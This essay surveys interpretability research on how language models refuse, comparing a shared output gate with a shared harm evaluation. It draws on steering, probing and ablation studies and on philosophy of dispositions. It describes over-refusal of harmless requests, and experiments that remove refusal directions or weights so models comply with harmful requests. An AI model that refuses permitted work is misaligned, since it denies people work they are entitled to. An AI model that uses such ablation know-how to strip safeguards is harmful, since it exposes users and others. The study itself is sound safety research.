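# Shared output gate or shared evaluation: what unites an AI system's behaviours

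## Two places where behaviours can share a mechanism

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Companies that make chat assistants train such a network further so that it answers most requests and declines some. The refusals tend to sound alike whatever prompted them. This could be because several behaviours depend on one part of the network, or because each has its own part that happens to produce similar text. Interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, has methods for telling these cases apart, and researchers have tried many of them on refusal.

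An assistant might receive three messages. One asks how to make a nerve agent, one asks for the phone number of a person who does not exist, and one asks how to kill the lights in a bedroom. The assistant might answer all three with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Only the first request is dangerous. The second has no correct answer, and the third is harmless but contains the word "kill". Researchers call the mistaken refusal of a harmless request over-refusal.

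Inside the model, the three may share only the component that writes the apology, with a separate assessment leading to it in each case. Or they may all trigger the same assessment, which the model also uses when it warns people or answers questions about right and wrong. The replies are identical either way, so reading more of them will not show which explanation is correct.

### Layers, positions and directions

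Nearly all the experiments on this question use transformers, the usual architecture for language models. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a small open model such as Llama-3.1-8B. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe two operations in each layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network (the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) combines and enriches what has arrived. Each operation adds its result to the vector that was already there:

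new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is a running total, stored as a vector, that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into probabilities for the next token.

An activation, meaning the value of that vector at some point in the computation, is identified by its layer and token position. The last token of the user's request and the last token before the reply both matter a great deal for refusal. The second comes slightly later because chat software inserts a few formatting tokens after the user's text. The model can use the whole request at both positions, because attention draws on all the tokens so far. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second.

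A direction is a line through the space of possible activations along which some property varies. How far a vector lies along the line is a single number, and that number may track how harmful a request is, or how likely a refusal is to follow. The commonest way to find a direction is the difference in means. Collect the activations for two sets of prompts, average each set, and subtract:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

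Suppose each vector held only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (4, 5) and (6, 7), with a mean of (5, 6). Two harmless prompts give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with a mean of (2, 2). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives v = (3, 4), which has length 5. We find how far a vector lies along v by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in v, adding the products and dividing by 5. The harmful mean scores 7.8 and the harmless mean 2.8. A new harmless prompt at (2, 1) scores 2.0, well on the harmless side.

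The method finds whatever differs on average between the two sets. If the model refused every harmful prompt and answered every harmless one, v combines a signal that the prompt is harmful with a signal that a refusal comes next, and the method can't separate them. Much of the disagreement over refusal directions results from this.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. In the toy example, a rule that labels anything above 5.3 as harmful would be a probe, and it would sort all the prompts correctly. That would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports an example in Falcon-Mamba, which is not a transformer. A probe could tell harmful from harmless prompts using one internal quantity, with a score of 0.95 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but that quantity did not control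 refusal.

To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change something during a run. Steering adds a direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength of the push. With α = 1, the harmless prompt at (2, 1) moves to (5, 5), and its score rises from 2.0 to 7.0, close to the harmful mean. If the model now refuses, steering along this direction is enough to produce a refusal. Ablation removes a direction or a component to test whether a behaviour needs it. Removing v from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero along v and is otherwise unchanged.

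Patching copies activations from one run into another. If two requests differ in one respect and the model refuses only one, copying some of the refused run's activations into the other tests whether those activations account for the difference. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, patched slices of moral content between closely matched requests to find which slice changes whether the model refuses.

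### One gate, or one judgment

An *output gate* is a late component that produces or blocks a type of reply, whatever the reason for it. "Late" refers here to causal order: the gate comes after the assessments that feed it. Drawn as a diagram, several judgments run into one gate:

```
request is dangerous ───────┐
answer is unknown ──────────┼──► output gate ──► "I'm sorry, I can't"
wording sounds dangerous ───┘
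```

A *shared evaluation* is an upstream representation that judges the situation and that several different behaviours use. "Judges" claims nothing about experience; it means that the internal state varies with, say, how harmful the request is. The arrows now fan out:

```
                            ┌──► refuse the request
                            ├──► add a warning
request ──► harm judgment ──┼──► answer "is this harmful?"
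                            └──► judge a third party's act
```

Each arrow leaving the judgment represents *uptake*, the causal link by which a judgment inside the model changes what the model does. If uptake is missing, a model may have a readable representation of harm and still answer a dangerous request, because nothing connects that representation to the reply. Uptake can also be partial, so that warnings, for example, depend on the harm judgment while refusals depend on something cruder.

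A model can have both a shared evaluation and a shared output gate. For example, one harm judgment might feed all four behaviours, with refusal passing through a gate that also takes input from a signal that the model doesn't know something. A model can also have neither, if training on separate sets of examples left it with separate habits that share only their wording. This leaves open whether a gate alone would be enough for a unified disposition, meaning one tendency that explains behaviour across many situations.

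There is fairly direct evidence that two of the three refusals from the opening, the nerve agent and the phone number, share a component. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four prompts, each pairing an unanswerable question with an answerable twin and a disallowed request with a harmless twin. In six models (three open models and a retrained version of each), they computed one direction for lack of knowledge and another for safety, each as a difference in means. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse prompts they had been answering, strongly in the retrained Llama and only weakly in the retrained Gemma.

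The team kept only those sets in which all six models refused both refusal prompts and answered both twins, so refusal itself was one of the differences between the averages. A common refusal component should therefore appear whether or not a common judgment produces it, and the result could look like a gate with two inputs in either case.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of refusals, with eleven categories from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The directions in Gemma-2-9B were much less alike, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 and some pairs close to perpendicular. Steering along any of them nevertheless had almost the same effect, raising refusals on harmful and harmless prompts together. But when the safety direction was ablated, the models still refused roughly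 30 to 50 percent of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. So there may be a common gate, but some refusals bypass it.

Over-refusal, as in the bedroom lights example, seems to use a mechanism that is at least partly separate. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that a single direction captures refusals of harmful requests across tasks, whereas the directions for over-refusal vary by task and span more dimensions. The two kinds of refusal were already distinguishable in the early layers.

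### Four outputs that tell them apart

Researchers cannot identify a shared evaluation from refusal rates, because steering the shared part would change refusal under both diagrams. The diagrams differ in what else would change. Suppose the model normally answers the question about the bedroom lights, and an experimenter steers the shared part upwards.

| Output | Test | If the shared part is a gate | If it is a shared evaluation |
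|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | "How do I kill the lights in my bedroom?" | Changes: the model refuses | Changes: the model refuses |
| Warning | Does any answer it gives contain a caution? | No change | Changes: a caution appears |
| Answering "is this harmful?" | "Could this request cause harm?" | No change: still "no" | Changes: "yes" |
| Judging a third party's act | "Dana asked a shop how to kill the lights in her bedroom. Did she do anything wrong?" | No change: still "no" | Changes: a harsher verdict |

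Ablating a shared output gate should make the model comply with a dangerous request while still describing it as dangerous, whereas ablating a shared evaluation should also remove the model's warnings and its verdicts that the request is dangerous.

Few experiments fill in the whole table. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which studies how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, notes that earlier work on refusal mechanisms typically checks whether models comply, not how good their replies are. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal only if the assistant states that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. Warnings and disclaimers do not count, but a stated refusal followed by the full answer does. This definition treats refusing and warning as separate outputs, and combining them would hide the difference between the table's columns. *Refuse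 without Refusal* (2026) also separates the formulaic statement of refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") from the rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. A gate could supply the formula without a judgment of harm, but the content of the rationale has to come from somewhere else.

A strong gate can also look like a shared evaluation. If it closes on everything, the model refuses to answer the question about harm too, and all four outputs appear to change. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, encountered this when they disabled the small set of weights that a model needs to write harmful content. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, then refused 91 percent of plain questions about whether a request was harmful, up from none. Once the team bypassed the refusals, the model still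 recognised 90 percent of the harmful requests, down from 99, so the refusals had hidden a judgment that was largely intact. Zhao and colleagues addressed a related ambiguity by making "Certainly" the answer that signals harm and "No" the answer that signals safety, so that a push towards refusing and a real change of judgment lead to opposite answers.

General damage to the model can also cause all four changes at once. When Orgad and colleagues tried to remove harm detection from Llama-3.1-8B, its trivia scores and the coherence of its text fell along with detection. An experiment on the shared part therefore needs a fifth measurement, on questions unrelated to harm.

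Real gates are less clear-cut than the pattern in the table. The clearest case so far comes from Reblitz-Richardson, who removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Refusals fell from 25 percent to zero, while the score on moral judgments barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). This result matches the gate column, but it covers only two of the four outputs, and the refusal rate was low to begin with.

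Orgad and colleagues got a less clear result when they removed weights that support refusal, using two methods, and then asked the models to detect harm. The share of harmless requests that Llama labelled harmful rose from 2 percent to 39 percent under one method and 63 percent under the other. The share of harmful requests that Qwen recognised fell from 99 percent to 63 or 18 percent, depending on the method. The models' explanations of why a request was harmful also got worse. If the refusal weights carried a shared evaluation of harm, removing them should make both models detect less harm. Qwen fits that prediction, but Llama labelled more requests harmful. It looks to me as if the removal damaged Llama too broadly, rather than taking away its ability to judge harm. The harsher method removed about 2,600 times as many weights as the other.

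### Why "late" does not mean "gate"

A component's depth is some evidence of whether it is a gate, but it doesn't replace the four measurements. Early layers tend to interpret the input and late layers tend to write the output, so a late component is more likely to be a gate. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a large number of more readable pieces called features. They sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models and scored each feature on how well it matched the tokens that activated it and how strongly it promoted particular words in the output. Features in the first half of the network mostly detected input, and features in the last third mostly drove output. An early feature that responded to the word "primary" was useless for steering because strongly amplifying it made the model repeat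 "school". A late feature for "hair" made the model mention hair in a fluent sentence.

However, individual features vary a lot around these averages. When Arad and colleagues looked only at the later layers and discarded the features with weak effects on output, steering success, measured as the average number of on-topic words in a short text, rose from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Many late features therefore have little effect on the output. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, which is a problem for any rule based on depth because refusal seems to depend heavily on those layers.

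Orgad and colleagues could reproduce the full effect of removing refusal by intervening on five to seven consecutive layers, 11 to 16 percent of the stack, somewhere between its middle third and its upper half. They take this narrowness as a sign of a gate. It is good evidence of a bottleneck, but a judgment of harm could pass through a bottleneck too. Son and colleagues found that the directions for two kinds of refusal, "I don't know" and "I'm not allowed", were most similar a quarter to halfway up the network, and that the part that distinguishes them emerged sharply only in the final layers. The component that doesn't depend on the reason for refusing therefore comes before the one that encodes the reason, which is the opposite of the order in the simple picture.

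"Late" can also refer to token position. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that an ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse before the first token of its reply, whereas a reasoning model first writes a chain of thought. In the four open models they studied, fixing the chain of thought made the outcome much more predictable, and in some of them small differences in its opening sentence could determine whether the model refused. An assessment of harm in that sentence is late by position, because it comes after the whole request and every formatting token, but it can still contribute to a refusal, a warning and a verdict on somebody else's conduct.

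## Which of the two a unified disposition requires

Suppose an assistant refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, warns a user who is mixing cleaning products, and condemns a character in a story who poisons a well. An aversion to harm could explain all three replies, but the replies alone do not show that a single tendency produced them. Philosophers argued about the same problem for people, and for fragile glasses, long before language models existed.

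The three views differ in how much internal structure they require. On the pattern view, the right behaviour is enough, whatever produces it. On the causal-basis view, something in the object has to produce the behaviour, but it can be a different thing in different cases. The evaluation view is the most demanding, because it holds that an attitude such as aversion to harm needs a common judgment on which many behaviours depend.

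### When the pattern is enough

The pattern view goes back to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In one of Ryle's examples, a person who believes that the ice is dangerously thin says so, objects when others deny it and draws conclusions from it, but also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other skaters. Philosophers call such a disposition many-track because it appears in many kinds of behaviour, whereas the solubility of salt appears only when salt dissolves.

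Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000) turns this idea into a general account. To believe something is to match its dispositional stereotype, the cluster of tendencies that people associate with the belief. Somebody who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to say so when asked, to feel surprise on finding none, and to infer that there is beer in the house. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient for the belief, and a missing one doesn't count against it if there is a good excuse, such as that speaking would set off a bomb. Personality traits work the same way. An extravert's brain makes her talkative and fond of parties, but being an extravert consists in having such tendencies, whatever her brain is like.

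In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) extends the account to valuing, fearing, loving and other attitudes, and tests it on two imaginary cases. In the first, a brain scan shows that Andi has stored the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall". If anyone asked her, though, she would guess three feet at most, and would be surprised to hear a zookeeper say six. In the second, aliens from Beta Hydri trade gold for molybdenum, feel pleasure at a successful trade and praise each other's deals. Nobody knows what is inside them, and they might even be solid balsa wood. Schwitzgebel expects most people to agree that Andi doesn't believe the sentence in her head and that the aliens value molybdenum over gold.

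If he is right, a model can have an attitude with either a gate or a shared evaluation. On his view, a model is averse to harm if it refuses, warns, answers and judges as a harm-averse agent would, including in situations nobody has tried, even if a different, unrelated part of the network produces each behaviour.

The account also allows mixed cases. Schwitzgebel's character Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, yet she feels suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel argues that once all her tendencies have been described, there is no further fact about what she really believes. Similarly, on this account, a model that warned people reliably but refused erratically would be partly averse to harm, and it would be a mistake to search its activations for whether it was really averse.

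### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, which is closely related to the pattern view. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. Block imagines programmers who list on tape every such conversation in which at least one side makes sense, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say at each point. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats the search after each new sentence from the user, matching the whole conversation so far. The machine can keep up any conversation for an hour, but Block concludes that it has the intelligence of a toaster and that any clever pun it makes is one a programmer thought of.

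Nobody could build this machine. Block assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences an hour, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence has to hold for any possible machine, practical or not. He claims only that some kinds of processing rule out intelligence, not that all minds must work alike. If Martians behaved as we do but processed information very differently, he would still call them intelligent.

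A table of this kind could produce every reply we expect from a harm-averse assistant, including warnings and judgments of other people's conduct. The aversion would belong to the programmers, and nothing in the machine would connect one reply with another.

Block's example concerns intelligence, so applying it to attitudes is a further step. However, he thinks older objections had already defeated behaviourism about attitudes. One is that different combinations of mental states can produce the same behaviour. A person in pain groans, but so might someone who feels no pain and badly wants to appear to be in pain. Similarly, an assistant might refuse dangerous requests because it is averse to harm, or because training gave it a strong tendency to look harmless to whoever is testing it.

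Schwitzgebel's account can answer the case of the pretender, because his stereotypes include conscious experiences and inferences as well as outward behaviour. The pretender has only the behaviour. The same reply would apply to Block's machine, which presumably feels no surprise and never works anything out. Schwitzgebel also uses this feature of his account to deal with Hilary Putnam's super-spartans, imaginary people who feel pain but never show it. They still have the inner experiences, and their desire to hide the pain is an ordinary excuse for the missing behaviour.

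He also makes a practical argument in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (March 2025). We care what people believe because we care how they will act, feel and reason. Suppose two friends, Trina and Jordan, are alike in all these ways but have different internal architectures, and we reserve the word "believes" for Trina. We would soon need another word for what she and Jordan have in common, and that word would be more useful than "believes".

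The answer to the pretender is much weaker for language models, because it relies on consciousness and nobody has settled whether models are conscious. Schwitzgebel therefore defines a substitute, belief*, for systems that have the right behavioural tendencies whether or not they have experiences. A model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it when it is relevant to other answers, rarely contradicts it, draws the obvious conclusions and doesn't change its answer without new evidence. But Block's machine could meet all these conditions for as long as its tape lasted. Since belief* doesn't require consciousness, only the practical argument is left to answer such cases.

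The practical argument depends on the pattern continuing beyond the cases that anyone has checked. Block mentions a simpler machine that would make this doubtful. It combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father". A safety-trained model could resemble this machine if it had a collection of narrow habits that covered the cases its developers thought of. It would then fail the pattern view's own standard, which includes what the model would do in untested situations. The pattern view can therefore survive Block's example as an account of what an attitude is. Its weakness is that a tester sees only a sample of the pattern, and the view gives no reason to expect the rest to match.

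### A cause for every disposition, but not always the same one

According to Block, Ryle thought brittleness was just the fact that a thing breaks easily, and denied that it causes the breaking. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, accept that dispositions don't cause anything, but argue that every disposition must have a causal basis. The basis of a glass's fragility is whatever feature of its structure combines with a knock to make it break. Their claim covers dispositions that only make an outcome probable, which matters for chat assistants because software usually picks each token partly at random. If a model refuses the same request on six runs out of ten, that tendency must still have a causal basis.

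They also argue that a disposition is distinct from its basis. The usual reason is that one disposition can have several bases. A wine glass and a dry biscuit are both fragile, but the structures that make them break have little in common, so fragility can't be identical to either structure. Petersson (1999) uses their work against Ryle in a discussion of desires, arguing that someone who calls an object fragile already claims to know something about its inner nature.

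Schlosser (2020) argues in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* that even behaviourists can use causal bases. Behaviourism seems circular because what a belief leads someone to do depends on that person's other beliefs and desires. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, avoid the circle by defining all the states together in one long sentence, with a variable in place of each mental term. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can do the same if they let the variables stand for the causal bases of behaviour. They would then be claiming that these bases exist without describing them.

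A causal basis in this sense could be an output gate, a shared evaluation or a collection of unrelated parts. One model could refuse through a gate and another through a dozen narrow habits, and both would be disposed to refuse. A single model could also have a different basis for refusing each kind of request.

One reason to ask for more than this is that a unified disposition is supposed to explain behaviour in many situations. If only the bases cause the behaviour, a dozen bases give a dozen explanations, and "the model is disposed to refuse" merely summarises them. Schwitzgebel would object that dispositions do explain things, since a glass can break because it was fragile. That is true, and we learn from the explanation that the knock need not have been hard. But we can't tell whether the same glass will crack in hot water without knowing what makes it fragile.

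It also matters which object has the disposition. Hoffman, in *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, defends the thesis that a physical object with a disposition must have some intrinsic characteristic that gives it the disposition. He considers an objection from J. L. Mackie that two objects could be identical inside and still have different dispositions. Chat services seem to be an example. A company can run one copy of a model on its own and another behind a separate filter that replaces dangerous answers with an apology. The second service refuses more often, although the two models are identical. On Hoffman's thesis, the extra tendency to refuse belongs to the service, which includes the filter, and the model inside is no more averse to harm than the other copy.

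### What a shared gate explains

The filter is an output gate outside the model, and a gate inside the model can do the same job. Such a gate is an adequate causal basis for a habit of refusing. It explains why requests with nothing else in common get the same apology, and why Joad and colleagues could steer along different directions with almost the same effect, which would be a coincidence without a common component.

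A gate also supports some predictions. If several kinds of refusal depend on it, strengthening it should make them all more common, and damaging it should make them all rarer. The gate is therefore a single point of failure, which is useful for a developer to know whether or not the model has anything like an attitude.

But a gate can close for unrelated reasons. A card terminal prints "declined" when the customer has no money, when she has typed the wrong PIN and when the phone line is down, and the same component prints the message each time. Understanding that component completely wouldn't tell us which customers the bank considers bad risks, or whether it would give one of them a mortgage. Similarly, a complete understanding of a model's refusal gate wouldn't tell us which new requests will close it, because that depends on the assessments that feed it. Nor would it tell us how the model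 behaves when it can't refuse, for example when it has to choose between two plans for a factory and one of them would poison a river.

In a unified disposition, the variety of the effects matters more than the variety of the causes. Human attitudes can have mixed inputs, as a gate does. A person may dislike a colleague for several unrelated reasons, and we still speak of one dislike. But that dislike affects many things, such as where the person sits at lunch and how she reads the colleague's emails. If its only effect were a standard phrase for declining invitations, it would hardly count as an attitude. A gate lacks this variety of effects because, by definition, it controls only one type of reply.

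### Recognising harm and being unmoved

A shared evaluation has the variety of effects that a gate lacks. The evaluation view is what *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023), following Schwitzgebel, calls a deep theory, one that identifies a belief with the feature that causes the surface pattern. If one harm judgment feeds a model's refusals, warnings and verdicts, we have reason to expect mistakes in all three to occur together. A model that wrongly judged a cleaning product to be harmless should fail to refuse, fail to warn and fail to blame the person who misused it. Separate habits would probably fail on different occasions.

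Schwitzgebel has objected to theories of this kind that a stored representation seems to be either present or absent, while a person can be anywhere between believing something and not believing it. This objection has less force for directions in a neural network, which allow for degrees. Another of his objections does apply to models, which is that it is hard to say which beliefs are stored and which are worked out when needed. For example, someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine and more than four. A model might likewise store one judgment of harm, or separate judgments of what is poisonous, illegal and cruel, and work out the rest from those. Experimenters can at least intervene on a model to find out.

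A bigger problem for the evaluation view is that someone could make the judgment and not care. Moral philosophers call such a person an amoralist. She knows that it would be wrong to poison the well but has no inclination to hold back. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith holds that anyone who judges an act to be right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational, as a severely depressed person might be. A fully rational amoralist would contradict this, so Smith denies that she makes real moral judgments. He compares her to a person blind from birth who has a reliable method of applying colour words, though it is at least doubtful that she means by them what sighted people mean. His opponents, among them David Brink, reply that the amoralist's judgments are genuine and that motivation is separate from judgment.

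An account of aversion to harm doesn't need to settle whether Smith or Brink is right. Smith holds that a judgment with no pull on behaviour isn't a proper moral judgment, while Brink holds that it is one, made by someone who lacks the motivation. Neither would describe the amoralist as averse to harm. A model whose evaluation recognised harm everywhere but never affected its behaviour would also lack the attitude.

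The pattern view leads to nearly the same conclusion by a different argument. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, considers people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but often act as if they were not. He treats the sincere judgment as a passing event and the belief as the wider pattern, which is mixed in these people, so they are somewhere between believing and not believing. He also doesn't draw a sharp line between judging something good and wanting it. He describes a neighbour, Ethan, who drove an expensive new pickup truck and couldn't afford a four-year university. If Ethan generally lived this way, it would be about equally accurate to say that he wanted the truck more than a university education, valued it more or thought it more important. A person whose judgments diverged completely from their wants would be unusual.

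Such cases are easier to produce in a neural network, where training may never create the uptake and an experimenter can remove it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) propose that a belief-like representation should be accurate, coherent (a model shouldn't represent both a claim and its negation as true), uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests meets only the first standard. A model that fails the last standard resembles the amoralist, because it has the representation but doesn't use it to produce its output.

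Herrmann and Levinstein wrote about belief, and an aversion requires more. A model trained to give the most damaging advice it could find would constantly use its judgment of harm, and so would a filter that labels messages as toxic. Both have uptake, but the model steers towards harm and the filter only reports it. Aversion to harm needs uptake that makes harmful outcomes less likely across more than one kind of behaviour.

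Smith's book also suggests how to look for it. He notes that when someone loses an argument about how to vote and changes her mind, her motivation normally changes too, at least if she is a good and strong-willed person. The equivalent experiment on a model is to change its harm judgment without changing the wording of the request, and see whether the refusal, the warning and the verdict change as well. Only checking whether judgment and behaviour agree would be a much weaker test, since both could depend on the same alarming words in the request.

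A model that still recognises harm after an experimenter blocks its refusals, as the OLMo-3 model did, has not necessarily become an amoralist. The intervention may only have stopped it from expressing its aversion to harm. Schwitzgebel suggests that an excusable failure is typically confined to particular circumstances, so that the rest of the pattern survives. If the model can no longer refuse but still warns people and chooses the safer of two plans, its aversion is intact and has lost one means of expression. If only its answers to direct questions about harm remain, it has very little aversion left.

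### Habits, attitudes and predictions

How much a unified disposition requires therefore depends on the claim. A claim that a model has a habit of output, such as declining with a particular phrase, requires only a reliable pattern and some causal basis. If the behaviours share an output gate, they are one habit with several triggers. Otherwise they may be several habits that sound alike, and the difference appears only when someone damages one and the others continue.

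On any of these views, a shared gate is not enough for the model to have an attitude, because an attitude has to show in more than one kind of behaviour. An evaluation without uptake is not enough either. The pattern view and the evaluation view still disagree about a system whose unrelated parts produce the whole pattern. I find the pattern view more convincing here, because if we refused to call this an "aversion", we would have no name for something we care about. But the disagreement has little practical importance, because a real model has limited room for separate rules, and covering an open-ended range of situations would take far too many of them, as with Block's tape. If a real model shows the whole pattern, the most likely reason is a shared evaluation with uptake. The requirements are the same if the attitude belongs to a persona the model adopts rather than to the network as a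 whole.

Someone who has to predict behaviour in new situations needs the shared evaluation most. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose she thinks a model is equally likely to have a shared harm judgment with uptake or separate habits. A shared judgment would give a 90 percent chance of good behaviour in each new kind of situation, and separate habits only 30 percent. Before any test, her estimate for a new kind of situation is the average, 60 percent. If the model behaves well in one, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a shared judgment from 50 to 75 percent, and her estimate for the next kind rises to 75 percent. A second success raises these figures to 90 and 84 percent, respectively.

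Successes outside the training examples therefore count as evidence of a shared evaluation even if nobody looks inside the model. Another thousand refusals of familiar requests would add almost nothing, because separate habits would be just as likely to produce them. Looking inside can be quicker, provided that the experiment shows the evaluation affecting the kind of behaviour that matters. Suppose the question is whether an assistant with access to a company's computers will delete safety records when told to. The experiment must then show that the assistant's harm judgment affects which commands it runs, not only what it writes in a chat window.

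## What activations and answers show without intervention

The easiest way to study a model's internals is to record its activations while it answers, without changing them. Researchers can do this for thousands of prompts and for many models at once. They have learned several facts about refusal this way that any theory has to fit. The recordings are less useful for telling a gate from an evaluation, mainly because harm and refusal usually occur together.

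### One direction with two names

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes a refusal direction as the difference in mean activations between 450 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of dangerous instructions, and 450 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), Llorente-Saguer also subtracts the Alpaca mean from the AdvBench mean but calls the result a harm direction. Llorente-Saguer points out that the arithmetic is the same. The two procedures read different tokens and test the direction differently. The first paper checks whether the direction changes refusals, while Llorente-Saguer checks whether it sorts prompts.

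The choice of name can affect how researchers interpret a direction. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier work often assumed that the refusal direction encoded harmfulness, and that some researchers believed removing it made the model represent a request as harmless.

The toy example from the first section shows why the name can't be read off the direction. The harmful prompts averaged (5, 6) and the harmless ones (2, 2), which gave v = (3, 4). Suppose the model refused all the harmful prompts and answered all the harmless ones. Harm might have added 3 to the first number while the coming refusal added 4 to the second. Or harm might have added 4 to the second number while the refusal added 3 to the first. Both give the same v, but they disagree about the two kinds of prompt that nobody recorded:

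| Request | Reply | Score along v if harm adds to the first number | Score along v if harm adds to the second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refused | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Harmful | Answered | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Harmless | Refused | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Harmless | Answered | 2.8 | 2.8 |

With the cut-off at 5.3, the probe in the third column detects refusals and the probe in the fourth detects harm. Both classify every prompt used to build them correctly.

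With all four cells filled, an experimenter can compare prompts that differ in only one respect. Subtracting the activations for answered harmful requests from those for refused harmful requests gives the refusal part. Subtracting the activations for refused harmless requests from those for refused harmful requests gives the harm part. The four cells provide two estimates of each part, which should agree if the effects of harm and refusal simply add up.

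Typical examples are hard to find for two of the four combinations of harm and refusal. The harmful requests that a model answers may be milder or oddly phrased, and the harmless requests that it refuses tend to contain alarming words. Zhao and colleagues found examples of all four combinations in three models, and reported that activations grouped by harm at the end of the user's request and by refusal just before the reply.

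Unanswerable questions are another kind of harmless request that models refuse. Son and colleagues trained a probe to tell disallowed requests from matched harmless ones, using activations from the last token before the reply. It was right 82 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the model. The same probe told unanswerable questions from matched answerable ones with 80 to 86 percent accuracy. A probe that detected only harm should have scored close to chance on those questions. So at the last token before the reply, a probe trained on safety examples seems to detect mostly that a refusal is coming.

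In the reverse test, a probe trained on unanswerable questions was about 95 percent accurate on questions of that kind but only 58 to 63 percent accurate on the safety pairs. It had presumably learned signs of missing knowledge, which dangerous requests lack. If both probes could detect only a shared refusal signal, transfer should have been about equally good in both directions.

### When a model refuses a harmless task

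Maskey and colleagues compared refusals of harmful requests with over-refusals inside Llama-3.1-8B. They put text into five tasks, including translation and sentiment analysis. Asking the model whether the sentence "How to kill a person?" is positive or negative is harmless whatever the sentence is about, so a refusal is a mistake. Their first set had 75 refusals of harmful requests, 48 over-refusals and 157 harmless requests that the model answered.

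Refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones were easiest to separate at layers 11 and 17 of the model's 32. At layer 12, the activations grouped most clearly by task, with a silhouette score of 0.45. This score compares how close each example is to its own group and to the nearest other group, where 0 means that the groups overlap and 1 that they are far apart. Within a task, grouping by whether the model refused never scored above 0.17, and peaked in later layers. A harmless translation request that the model wrongly refuses therefore has much the same activations in the middle of the network as any other translation request.

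Maskey and colleagues then extended the study to twelve tasks and 3,725 prompts, and computed a separate refusal direction for each task. In Llama, a single direction captured 79.7 percent of the set of directions for harmful requests, but only 46.9 percent for over-refusals. This is the main evidence that over-refusal varies by task and takes up more dimensions. The evidence is much weaker in the other two models, where the figures were 78.9 and 74.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and 73.5 and 67.3 percent for Gemma-3-4B. Maskey and colleagues treat the finding about harmful requests as nearly general and the one about over-refusal as established only in Llama.

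Even in Llama, some of the variation could be noise. Of the 233 over-refusals in the larger set, 155 came from one task, picking out keywords, while several other tasks supplied three or fewer. Averages over so few prompts are unreliable, so they can differ between tasks even when the underlying direction is the same.

The two kinds of refusal also had different directions. At layer 17 of Llama, the direction for harmful requests and the average direction for over-refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41, which rose to 0.67 in the larger set. In Gemma-3 it was 0.90. The same confound makes it hard to conclude from this that Llama has two refusal mechanisms. The direction for harmful requests comes from comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, so it contains harm as well as refusal. The direction for over-refusals comes from comparing only harmless prompts, so it should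 contain refusal and perhaps alarming wording, but little or no harm.

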